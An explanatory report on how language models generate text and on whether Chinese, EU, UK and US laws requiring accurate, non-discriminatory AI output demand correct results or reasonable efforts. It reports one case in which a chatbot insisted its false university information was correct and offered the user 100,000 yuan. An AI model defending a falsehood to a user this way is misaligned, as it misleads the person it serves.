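# Technical limits of accuracy and non-discrimination requirements for generative models

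## What does it mean for a language model's output to be accurate or non-discriminatory?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots run on such models, and organisations use them to answer customers, summarise records and sort job applications. Several laws now require their output to be accurate and not to discriminate. Whether anyone can comply depends partly on engineering and partly on what the words mean. "Accurate" has at least three senses, while "discriminate" has two in law and a looser one in everyday speech. A legal duty can also require either a correct outcome or a serious attempt at one.

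### Predicting text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller values to other words. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words.)

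The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. During training, the model predicts each next word in a body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given that word a slightly higher probability. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. The result is a base model, a model trained only to predict text.

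A base model can learn a great deal by predicting the next word. Some knowledge of arithmetic helps it predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is", and some knowledge of literary history helps it complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". Jurafsky and Martin also give the example "The professor said that". If the training text mostly continues with "he", the model will favour "he". The model learns facts and stereotypes through the same procedure, which cannot distinguish between them.

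To produce an answer, the software picks one word at random, weighted by the probabilities, so it would pick "all" 44 times in 100. It adds the word to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the example model assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats these steps until the model produces a special end marker. The same process answers questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is highly probable, and after "Charles", so is "Darwin".

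A language model assigns probabilities to words, not to facts. A false sentence can have a high probability because many web pages repeat it. Even when the model favours the true word, sampling can still pick a different one. If the correct year has a probability of 0.9 and wrong years share the rest, about one answer in ten will contain a wrong year.

### Why the same question gets different answers

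The same prompt can produce different outputs, most obviously because the software draws words at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely words, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Developers have a reason to avoid zero, because *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that text is more varied and closer to human language when the software does not always pick the most likely word.

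Even at a temperature of zero, commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round after each step, the order can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets 0, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A small difference can change which word the model ranks highest, and the two answers diverge from that word on. Engineers can remove the effect by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the model somewhat.

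Making a model's answers repeatable would not make them true, though. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. With the randomness switched off, the model might have given the same wrong date all three times.

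### From model to system

A base model makes a poor assistant. When researchers instructed an early one to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They train the model on example instructions with suitable responses. They also have people or other models choose the better of two answers, then adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more probable. For tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, they reward correct results.

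Ratings record a preference between the available answers, and the preferred answer may still be false. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer, chosen over "Yes", included the claim that Americans call all processed, bottled foods "smoothies".

Users interact with a system, which consists of a model and the components around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When a user types a question, the system puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before it. The model may then generate intermediate reasoning or a search query before it answers. In retrieval, the system fetches documents when the question is asked and adds them to the model's input. The model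 still generates its answer word by word, so the answer can depart from the documents. A separate output filter may then block or change the answer after the model has written it.

Different companies may control these parts. The provider builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use, as when a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. A deployer that rewrites the system prompt or replaces the document collection changes the outputs without changing the model's parameters. A false answer may therefore come from the training text, post-training, a bad document or random sampling. Testing the model alone can make the finished product seem better or worse than it is.

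### Why there is no entry to correct

A database stores each fact in its own place. If a company's customer table lists the wrong birthday for someone, a clerk can correct that row, and every later query returns the new date. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database", which correctly explains that the model contains no lookup step and that any searching happens outside it. Training produces parameters, and *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) describes facts and language patterns as mixed together across billions of them.

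Attempts to locate individual facts within a model support this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced how models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". For most of the facts they examined, several layers (successive stages of the computation) had to act in sequence. Most facts also had at least one backup route, a different set of layers that could produce the same answer.

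Whether a model answers correctly also depends on the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed individual facts through a model's training. In nearly half of the cases they tested, a model that could already produce a fact in one question format failed to produce it in another format that it otherwise handled competently. Disabling small groups of components could also damage the answer to an open question, such as one about France's capital, while leaving the answer to the multiple-choice version largely intact. A developer who trains away a wrong answer to one question may therefore leave the same error in the answer to another. Both teams worked with fairly small open models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the details may differ in the largest models, but those are mostly transformers too, a design that contains no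 table of facts.

Zhao and colleagues trained language models to fetch many facts from an external, editable database, and *Co-LMLM* (2026) develops the idea further. Both are research designs, and they are appealing because ordinary models have no such database.

### Three senses of accuracy

A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. Hallucinations are troublesome because they are plausible, as the three wrong birthdays were. An invented character in a short story is not a hallucination, because nobody presents her as real. Neither is an abstention, such as "I don't know".

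Some researchers use "hallucination" for text that the model's input does not support, whether or not the text is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the input). If a doctor's letter gives the wrong dose of a drug, a summary that repeats the dose is faithful to the letter but false, and silently correcting the dose would make the summary true but unfaithful.

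In the plainest sense, accuracy is a property of a single statement. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate because it is true, and anyone who knows the answer can check it without considering the system's other outputs.

Engineers usually use "accuracy" to mean a rate. They assemble a test set of questions with known answers, which the model should not have seen in training, and calculate the share it answers correctly. This share, called statistical accuracy, describes the model's performance only on the kind of question tested. A model that scores 98% on capital cities may do much worse on the mayors of small towns. The score also doesn't identify which future answers will be wrong.

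In data protection, "accuracy" is a property of the records held about a person. The ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, a consultation paper from the UK's data protection regulator, reserves the term for whether personal data is correct and up to date, and uses "statistical accuracy" for the performance of the system. In the paper's example, a firm that uses a model to summarise customer complaints needs both, because the summary must reflect the documents well and its information about the customer must be correct. Accuracy also depends on what the data is used for, so an address from 2019 is fine in a historical archive but not in a delivery system.

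The difference between these senses of accuracy is clearest when a good system makes a mistake about a particular person. Suppose a system answers 99.9% of questions about people correctly but falsely states that a certain teacher has a conviction for fraud. Its statistical accuracy is excellent, but what it says about her is wrong, and more correct answers about other people would not fix that.

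### Discrimination, direct and indirect

Discrimination law protects people on the basis of certain traits, called protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion or disability. A text predictor can discriminate when, for example, an employer uses it to screen job applications. The employer's system gives the model a CV, followed by "Should we invite this applicant to an interview? Answer:", and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method for deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Anything in the CV that changes those two probabilities can change the decision, even if it is irrelevant to the job.

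Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in the US, means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Suppose the employer submits one CV twice, changing only the name from Emily to Fatima. The probability of "yes" drops from 0.62 to 0.45, and Fatima gets no interview. The qualifications are identical, so the drop comes from what the name signals about ethnicity or religion.

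Indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact, occurs when a neutral practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Suppose a system rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women have such a gap, many of the women because they took time off to raise children. The system passes 900 men and 700 women. Deleting names and sex from the CVs would change nothing, because the system already applies the same rule to everyone. Whether this is unlawful depends on whether the employer can justify the rule, which will be hard if a career gap has no bearing on how well people do the work. A driving test for delivery drivers may also exclude more people from some groups than from others, but it is easier to defend because the job requires driving.

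Offensive or stereotyped wording is a separate matter. The same system might recommend an applicant for interview but add, in its note to the recruiter, that "like most women her age, she will probably put family first". This wording demeans her even though she gets the interview. In the other two cases, the applicants are rejected, though the letters they receive may be polite.

The three also require different evidence to detect. Insulting wording is visible in a single output. Detecting direct discrimination requires comparing two applications that differ only in the sign of group membership, and repeating the comparison many times because random sampling can also produce differences. Indirect discrimination is visible only in the totals, not in any single rejected CV.

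### Duty of result and duty of effort

A duty of result is a legal duty that someone breaks whenever the required outcome does not occur, however careful they were. A duty of effort is one that they meet by taking suitable measures, even if some outputs are still wrong. For example, a seller who promises delivery by Friday has a duty of result. A surgeon has a duty of effort, because they owe the patient competent care but do not guarantee a cure.

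Language models answer so many questions that even a low error rate produces many wrong answers. A system that is right 99.9% of the time and answers a million questions a day gives a thousand wrong answers daily. If the law requires every answer to be true, each of those is a breach. Raising accuracy to 99.99% would still leave a hundred breaches a day. To have an even chance of getting through one day without a mistake, the system would have to be right about 99.99993% of the time, or make about seven errors in ten million answers, assuming that errors are independent of each other. Computer scientists have also proved that some error is unavoidable under certain conditions.

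Under a duty of effort, the same provider may not be in breach at all if, for example, it tested the system before release, added retrieval, told users how often answers are wrong and fixed the faults they reported. But even at 99.9% accuracy, it may have failed in its duty if it left out a cheap and well-known measure that would have halved the errors, while another company that works on harder questions and takes every sensible precaution complies at 97%.

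Whether a system complies also depends on which result the law requires. "No false statement about any person" and "at least 99.5% correct on this test set" are both duties of result, and our imaginary system could well meet the second even though it fails the first. Non-discrimination rules differ in the same way. A rule might forbid any single decision that depends on an applicant's name, or it might require only that the selection rates of men and women stay within a set distance of each other. A duty of effort avoids these thresholds, but somebody has to decide which measures were suitable, and that depends on how well the available ones work.

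## What do the laws require: correct outputs or reasonable efforts?

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules under which AI-generated content "shall be true and accurate" (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). The final rules, issued three months later, instead require companies to take "effective measures" to make the content more accurate. Laws in Europe and the United States also mostly require reasonable efforts on accuracy, though some are worded more strictly. Discrimination law is stricter. An employer can break it by treating an applicant worse because of her ethnicity, even if it chose its software carefully.

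### China's draft and final measures

The draft required providers to achieve specific results, rather than make reasonable efforts, at several stages. Article 7 applied to everything a model learned from, and providers had to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 12 banned content that discriminated on the basis of a user's race, nationality or sex. If a user reported an output that broke the rules, Article 15 gave the provider three months to retrain the model so that it would not generate such content again. A provider that refused to correct a violation, or committed a serious one, faced suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000).

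It was unclear how developers could comply with this. Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, called fact-checking all the training data "a herculean task" and judged that ERNIE, the Chinese search company Baidu's model, could not fully meet the rules. Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that Chinese companies and lawyers also had doubts, because developers train models on the open web and on synthetic data (text generated by other models). The retraining deadline was no easier to meet, because a model retrained to correct an error in one answer can still make it in others.

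*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect in final form on 15 August 2023. In the translation in the legal archive AGORA, Article 4(5) requires providers to "employ effective measures" to "increase the accuracy and reliability of generated content". Article 7(4) uses the same wording for the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. A provider whose model still gets a date wrong has therefore not broken either article, as long as its measures were effective.

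The rules on discrimination changed less, because the draft already included a duty of effort. It required providers to "adopt measures" against discrimination when choosing data, training the model and running the service. The final Article 4(2) keeps this duty, inserts the word "effective" and adds health to the list of protected characteristics. The final text omits the draft's separate ban in Article 12. Article 14 keeps retraining as one way to deal with illegal content, but without the three-month deadline. The measures no longer set their own fines, although regulators can suspend a service and impose penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

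In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the revision as a move from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct. They attribute this partly to technical difficulty, because developers who rely on web text cannot practically guarantee that their data is accurate. They also think comments from companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi influenced the text, which gained three articles promoting the AI industry. The revision is therefore weaker evidence of technical limits than it first appears, because a government that wanted its companies to catch up with American ones had a reason to relax the rules even if strict compliance was merely expensive.

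The final text kept one duty of result on falsehoods. Article 4(1) prohibits "fake and harmful information", along with incitement to subversion and the promotion of terrorism, and makes no exception for a provider that took care. The draft had prohibited "false information" whether or not it was harmful. A wrong birthday would have violated the draft but probably does not violate the final text. An invented report of a bank collapse might violate both.

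The measures still apply. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (November 2026) cited them as the basis for its register of services that can influence public opinion. By 31 October that year, 1,245 services had completed the filing procedure.

### A pass mark of 90 per cent

For services that go through filing, China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, specifies what counts as the "effective measures" a provider must take. The numbers below come from the English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

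The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics, violence, obscenity and harmful falsehoods, and nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and failures in sensitive services such as medical information. To test a model, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It must update the bank at least monthly. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and judge the answers by hand. They use automatic tools, such as keyword searches and classification models, to judge the answers to at least 1,000 more. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

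This is a duty of result, but it applies to the overall failure rate rather than to each answer. A model can give 99 discriminatory answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The test questions target the listed risks, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that 10% of everyday answers are discriminatory.

The standard sets one pass mark for all the risks together and no separate one for discrimination. Suppose a provider writes exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on gender discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those 50. A model that gave discriminatory answers to all of them and acceptable answers to everything else would score about 97.5% and pass comfortably. If the provider wrote 50 questions for each of the nine discrimination risks, about 225 would appear in the sample, and the model could fail 100 of them and still pass if its other answers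 were acceptable.

Providers cannot reach 90% simply by having the model refuse difficult questions, because testers also measure how often it refuses. Providers must build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank includes questions about gender, age, occupation, health, and China's history and political system. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

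The standard is much less strict about accuracy. Providers must use "technical measures" to reduce errors and bring content closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The assessor reads the technical documents to check whether such measures exist, but the standard sets no minimum share of true answers. Gross inaccuracy is among the 31 risks only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information, so a general chatbot could pass even if it got many capital cities wrong.

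The same difference appears in the rules on training data. A provider must reject any source, such as a website, if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, inspectors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also check at least a tenth of the data automatically, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers discrimination, defamation and harmful false information, but not ordinary factual error, so a page that gives the wrong height for a mountain is acceptable. The standard requires accuracy checks only for the examples that human annotators prepare to teach a model particular tasks. If a sample from a batch is inaccurate, the annotators must redo the batch.

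### How Chinese courts read the measures

A Chinese court has applied the accuracy rule to a hallucination. In early 2025, a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it replied that the information was correct, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

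He lost in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at the firm King & Wood Mallesons, the court read Article 4(5) as a duty about conduct and not as a guarantee of error-free results. A general chatbot receives an enormous range of unpredictable questions, and the court considered that checking every answer for accuracy was beyond what the provider could technically do. It also declined to apply strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect without having been careless. Generative AI is a service, it held, and lacks the stable, inspectable quality of a product. (The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes the opposite view of software and counts it as a product.)

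The provider still had to warn users conspicuously that answers might be wrong, and to use the technical measures common in the industry so that its service was about as reliable as the market average. The court found that it had done both. The court expects more of providers in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

A standard based on the market average rises as providers improve. If most adopt a method that halves the error rate, a provider without it will start to look careless, even though its own model has got no worse. But if the whole industry neglects a useful measure, no provider will look careless by comparison. Liang had shown no actual loss, so the case does not settle what happens when a false answer injures someone.

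In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court gave all Chinese courts similar guidance. Its *Opinions on Trying AI-Related Disputes According to Law* (2026) make liability depend on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide whether a developer or provider was at fault, judges weigh factors including the measures it took to prevent the harm and what was technically possible. At the press conference, the court official Zhou Jiahai said that providers cannot foresee every prompt, so the law cannot require them to predict, review and block each infringing output in advance (Zhong, *Who Is Liable When AI-Generated Content Infringes Rights?*, 2026). But once a person notifies the provider that an output violates their rights, the provider must act promptly or it is liable for the damage.

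Under the guidance, businesses may also be liable if their algorithms offer people different prices for the same goods without reasonable justification and this causes harm, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

### Personal data in the EU and the UK

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A birthday, a job title or a criminal conviction that a model attributes to a named person can all be personal data. The EU has no general rule requiring chatbot output to be true.

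The article contains both kinds of duty. The word "accurate" describes a result, but the rest of the sentence requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A company could argue from this later wording that it owes only reasonable steps, while a person falsely described as a criminal could argue from the word "accurate" that the statement was a breach as soon as the model generated it.

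A 2024 report by the ChatGPT task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which Europe's data protection authorities cooperate, leans towards the stricter reading. The task force accepted that ChatGPT works with probabilities and may invent things, but observed that users are likely to take its answers as fact. A notice that answers may be wrong is therefore useful, and the company must give users that information anyway, but the task force did not consider it enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. Nor can a company use technical impossibility to excuse a breach of the GDPR.

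The task force rejected developers' easiest defence without specifying an error rate or a set of measures that would be enough. Its report is a preliminary view shared by regulators, not a judgment, so a court could give "every reasonable step" more weight. Several people have brought complaints that depend on this question after chatbots invented serious accusations about them.

The UK kept the same wording when it left the EU, but its regulator, the ICO, ties the accuracy required to the system's purpose. Summaries of customers' complaints must be accurate, but storylines that a game designer generates with a model need not be, even if they include fictional episodes about real people. The ICO also expects providers and deployers to explain how reliable a system is and to prevent people from using it for purposes that require more accuracy than it has.

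The ICO's approach is easier to apply to a single-purpose product than to a general chatbot, which may write a comic poem about a politician and then answer a question about her voting record. The provider could describe its chatbot as a writing aid, for which accuracy matters little. But if it advertises the chatbot as a way to look things up, or knows that people use it for that, the ICO's approach suggests a higher standard, even if the product is labelled "for entertainment", because the label would not change how customers use it.

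### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it answers factual questions.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. This is a duty of result because the system must reach that level, but the duty concerns statistical accuracy and tolerates individual errors. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The provider must declare the accuracy level and metric in the instructions. If it declares that a system classifies 95% of documents correctly, a customer who measures 80% on the same kind of document has specific grounds for complaint, though someone must still decide whether 95%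 was appropriate.

Article 10 imposes a demanding duty of effort regarding data. Its history resembles that of the Chinese measures. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required training, validation and test data to be "free of errors and complete", and the final text adds "to the best extent possible". Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those they find.

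A 2026 EU regulation postponed most of the act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that would give phrases such as "appropriate level" a practical meaning were late. A provider of a CV-screening system therefore does not have to meet Article 10 or 15 until December 2027.

The amended act also permits the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. To find out whether a system rejects more applicants of one ethnicity, for example, a company usually has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data and normally forbids using. If anonymous or artificial data would work, the company must use that instead.

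### Equality law

EU equality directives have prohibited discrimination at work on grounds such as race, sex, religion, disability and age for many years, so employers must already comply with that prohibition before December 2027. The directives apply whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a language model makes the selection.

EU law prohibits direct discrimination even by those who made reasonable efforts to avoid it. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs where one person "is treated less favourably than another" on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. An employer whose system rejects Fatima but would have invited Emily cannot defend itself by proving that it bought a reputable product and did not intend to discriminate. In the 1990 *Dekker* case, about an employer that refused to hire a pregnant woman, the EU's Court of Justice held that liability does not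 depend on fault.

The rules on indirect discrimination are less strict. An employer may use a neutral rule that disadvantages a group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an "appropriate and necessary" way to achieve it. If another system selects equally good employees while disadvantaging women half as much, the employer will struggle to show that its current system is necessary. Careful testing would show the employer that a better alternative exists, but it doesn't make an unjustified rule lawful.

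These laws cover decisions and treatment in particular areas, such as employment, and generally do not regulate text itself. A chatbot that repeats a stereotype in reply to an idle question has usually not denied anyone a job or a service, so European equality law mostly does not apply. Where that law does apply, fair treatment in 999 other cases is no defence for a single discriminatory rejection. The Chinese standard would count the stereotyped answer as a failure, but a model could still pass with an overall score of at least 90%.

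### The United States

The American rule with the strongest wording on truth applies to the government's own purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office told federal agencies how to carry out the order. The memorandum requires agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models.

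The first is "truth-seeking", under which models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Any hallucination in reply to a factual question would breach this principle if it were taken literally, but the memorandum's enforcement terms are much gentler. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency may request more, such as accuracy test scores or bias evaluation results, but the memorandum sets no minimum score. The contract must allow termination if a vendor "refuses to take corrective action" on a violation the agency has identified. A vendor that tries to fix the error is therefore much safer than one that ignores it, so in practice the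 rule is largely a duty of effort.

The second principle, "ideological neutrality", concerns political slant rather than discrimination against people. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. An unintentional slant does not violate that sentence, although the same principle also requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan. A vendor might check for slant by sending the model pairs of prompts on political topics and comparing the answers, but this test would not reveal whether a CV-screening system prefers men.

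The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not bind companies that sell only to private customers. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has proposed a statement on AI and truthful outputs that would apply more broadly.

Federal employment law already prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, whether or not the employer uses AI. Some states have tried to add duties specific to AI. Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. That was a duty of effort, and a company that followed the prescribed steps, including impact assessments, would have been presumed to have taken such care.

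Colorado postponed the act and then, in 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved in a decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions, and give people a chance to correct wrong data and obtain a human review. A company can do all of this reliably whatever the quality of its language model. Discriminatory decisions remain unlawful under Colorado's ordinary civil rights law.

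Connecticut's act instead treats bias testing as a mitigating factor. An employer accused of discrimination can point to the tests it ran, which may count in its favour but are not a complete defence. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives companies a reason to test without letting them use a favourable report to dismiss the complaint of someone the system did treat unfairly. How much it encourages testing will depend on how much credit courts give. If they give little, a nervous company may prefer not to create a record of its system's faults.

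### A proposed duty to tell the truth

No law in force in Europe or America requires the provider of a general chatbot to make it truthful about the world at large. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that the law should require this. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Millions of invented footnotes could gradually damage education, science and public debate, even though each one may harm nobody enough to justify a lawsuit.

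Existing law handles inaccurate output badly because its rules are tied to a particular victim or sector. Data protection law covers statements about people, and product liability law covers certain kinds of damage. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find truth-related duties for some professions and institutions, including science, education, archives and libraries, and propose a similar duty for providers of language models. They also draw on a case about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested defamatory search terms next to a man's name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google could be liable, but in principle only once it knew of the violation.

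Their proposal is closer to a duty of effort than the paper's title suggests. Providers would have to reduce careless speech and align their models better with the truth, through open and democratic processes, but they would not have to guarantee that every sentence was correct.

If a law requires true answers, somebody has to decide what is true. That is easy for the capital of Australia or the boiling point of water, but users also ask about the causes of a war, the effects of a tax or the safety of a new drug. A government that can punish "untrue" answers to such questions can also punish answers it finds inconvenient. The Chinese standard makes the two hard to separate, because it measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception" and lists harm to the national image among the risks that a model must avoid. The American memorandum comes from a very different government, but it also leaves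 officials to judge whether a model's answers are truthful.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell anticipate part of this problem, so they want public participation rather than a list of truths drawn up by companies or ministers. Public participation is more convincing as a safeguard against a single company's bias than as a way to settle disputed facts, since a majority can be wrong too. A narrower duty would avoid most of the difficulty. The law could require providers to test and reduce errors on questions with documented answers, check that cited sources exist, and make models express uncertainty where the evidence is mixed. This duty would miss some careless speech, but a court could apply it without first settling disputed questions such as the causes of the First World War.

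### The rules side by side

| Rule | Operative words | Kind of duty | Date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, draft measures, Art. 4(4) | content "shall be true and accurate" | Result | April 2023 | Replaced |
| China, Interim Measures, Arts. 4(2), 4(5), 7(4) | "effective measures" | Effort | August 2023 | In force |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025, content risks including discrimination | pass rate "not less than 90 percent" | Result, as a rate | November 2025 | In force |
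| China, GB/T 45654-2025, accuracy | "technical measures" | Effort | November 2025 | In force |
| EU GDPR, Art. 5(1)(d) | "accurate"; "every reasonable step" | Disputed mixture | May 2018 | In force |
| UK GDPR, Art. 5(1)(d) | Same as EU | Mixture; purpose sets the standard | January 2021 | In force |
| EU AI Act, Art. 10 | "to the best extent possible" | Effort | December 2027 for most systems | Adopted, postponed |
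| EU AI Act, Art. 15 | "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Result, as a rate | December 2027 for most systems | Adopted, postponed |
| EU equality directives | "treated less favourably" | Result; indirect discrimination can be justified | From 2000 | In force |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | "shall be truthful" | Worded as result, enforced largely as effort | December 2025 | In force until December 2027 unless extended |
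| Colorado, 2024 act | "reasonable care" | Effort | Never applied | Replaced |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Specific procedural steps | January 2027 | Adopted, not yet in force |
| Connecticut act | Bias testing as a mitigating factor | Result, with credit for effort | 2026 | Adopted |

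## Can a language model be built that never states a falsehood?

China's 2023 draft would have made every false sentence a breach. A program can avoid stating falsehoods by answering every question with "I don't know". Several groups of computer scientists have published proofs that language models must make errors, but each proof shows only that a model cannot avoid errors while also doing something else, such as answering every question or matching the statistics of its training text. The proofs therefore don't show that nobody can stop hallucinations, as some journalists have concluded. A proof matters to a provider only if the provider needs its model to do the other thing that the proof assumes.

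### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the most general proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They replace the real world with a "formal world", in which a function f assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. They define a language model as any computer program that takes a piece of text and always returns another. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

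The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of all the models, in which each stage of a model's training is a separate entry. (A program can generate such a list for a class that includes every existing language model.) All possible questions are numbered too. The correct answers, given by f, are then chosen so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

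A small change to the argument gives every model infinitely many errors. Suppose the correct answer to question 10 is chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 to 10, the correct answer to question 11 to differ from those of models 1 to 11, and so on. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it. The argument also works for any single model, because the list can consist of that model and its training stages.

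The weakness is that f depends on the models' answers. If question 1 is "What is the capital of Australia?" and model 1 answers "Canberra", then Canberra is wrong in the constructed world. The theorem shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, but a provider needs its model to be right only in the real one. Xu and colleagues reply that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one. That doesn't follow, because the function that a particular model gets wrong may have nothing to do with any question people ask.

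Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether that program will eventually stop running. A system that must answer yes or no to all such questions will therefore get some of them wrong, as Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*. These questions have fixed answers that do not depend on the system, so this is a more convincing limit than the constructed world. But it still concerns a system that may not say "I don't know". In Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's formal world, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer because f allows only one right answer.

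### How infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by showing that there is a single set of correct answers for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then prove that, whatever the correct answers are, suitable training can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero. This requires enough good training examples and advance knowledge of how long users' inputs tend to be.

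Input length matters because the number of possible inputs up to any given length is finite, even if only one input in a million exceeds that length. A large enough collection of users' questions will therefore include nearly all those that users are likely to send, and a model that merely memorises can repeat the stored answers.

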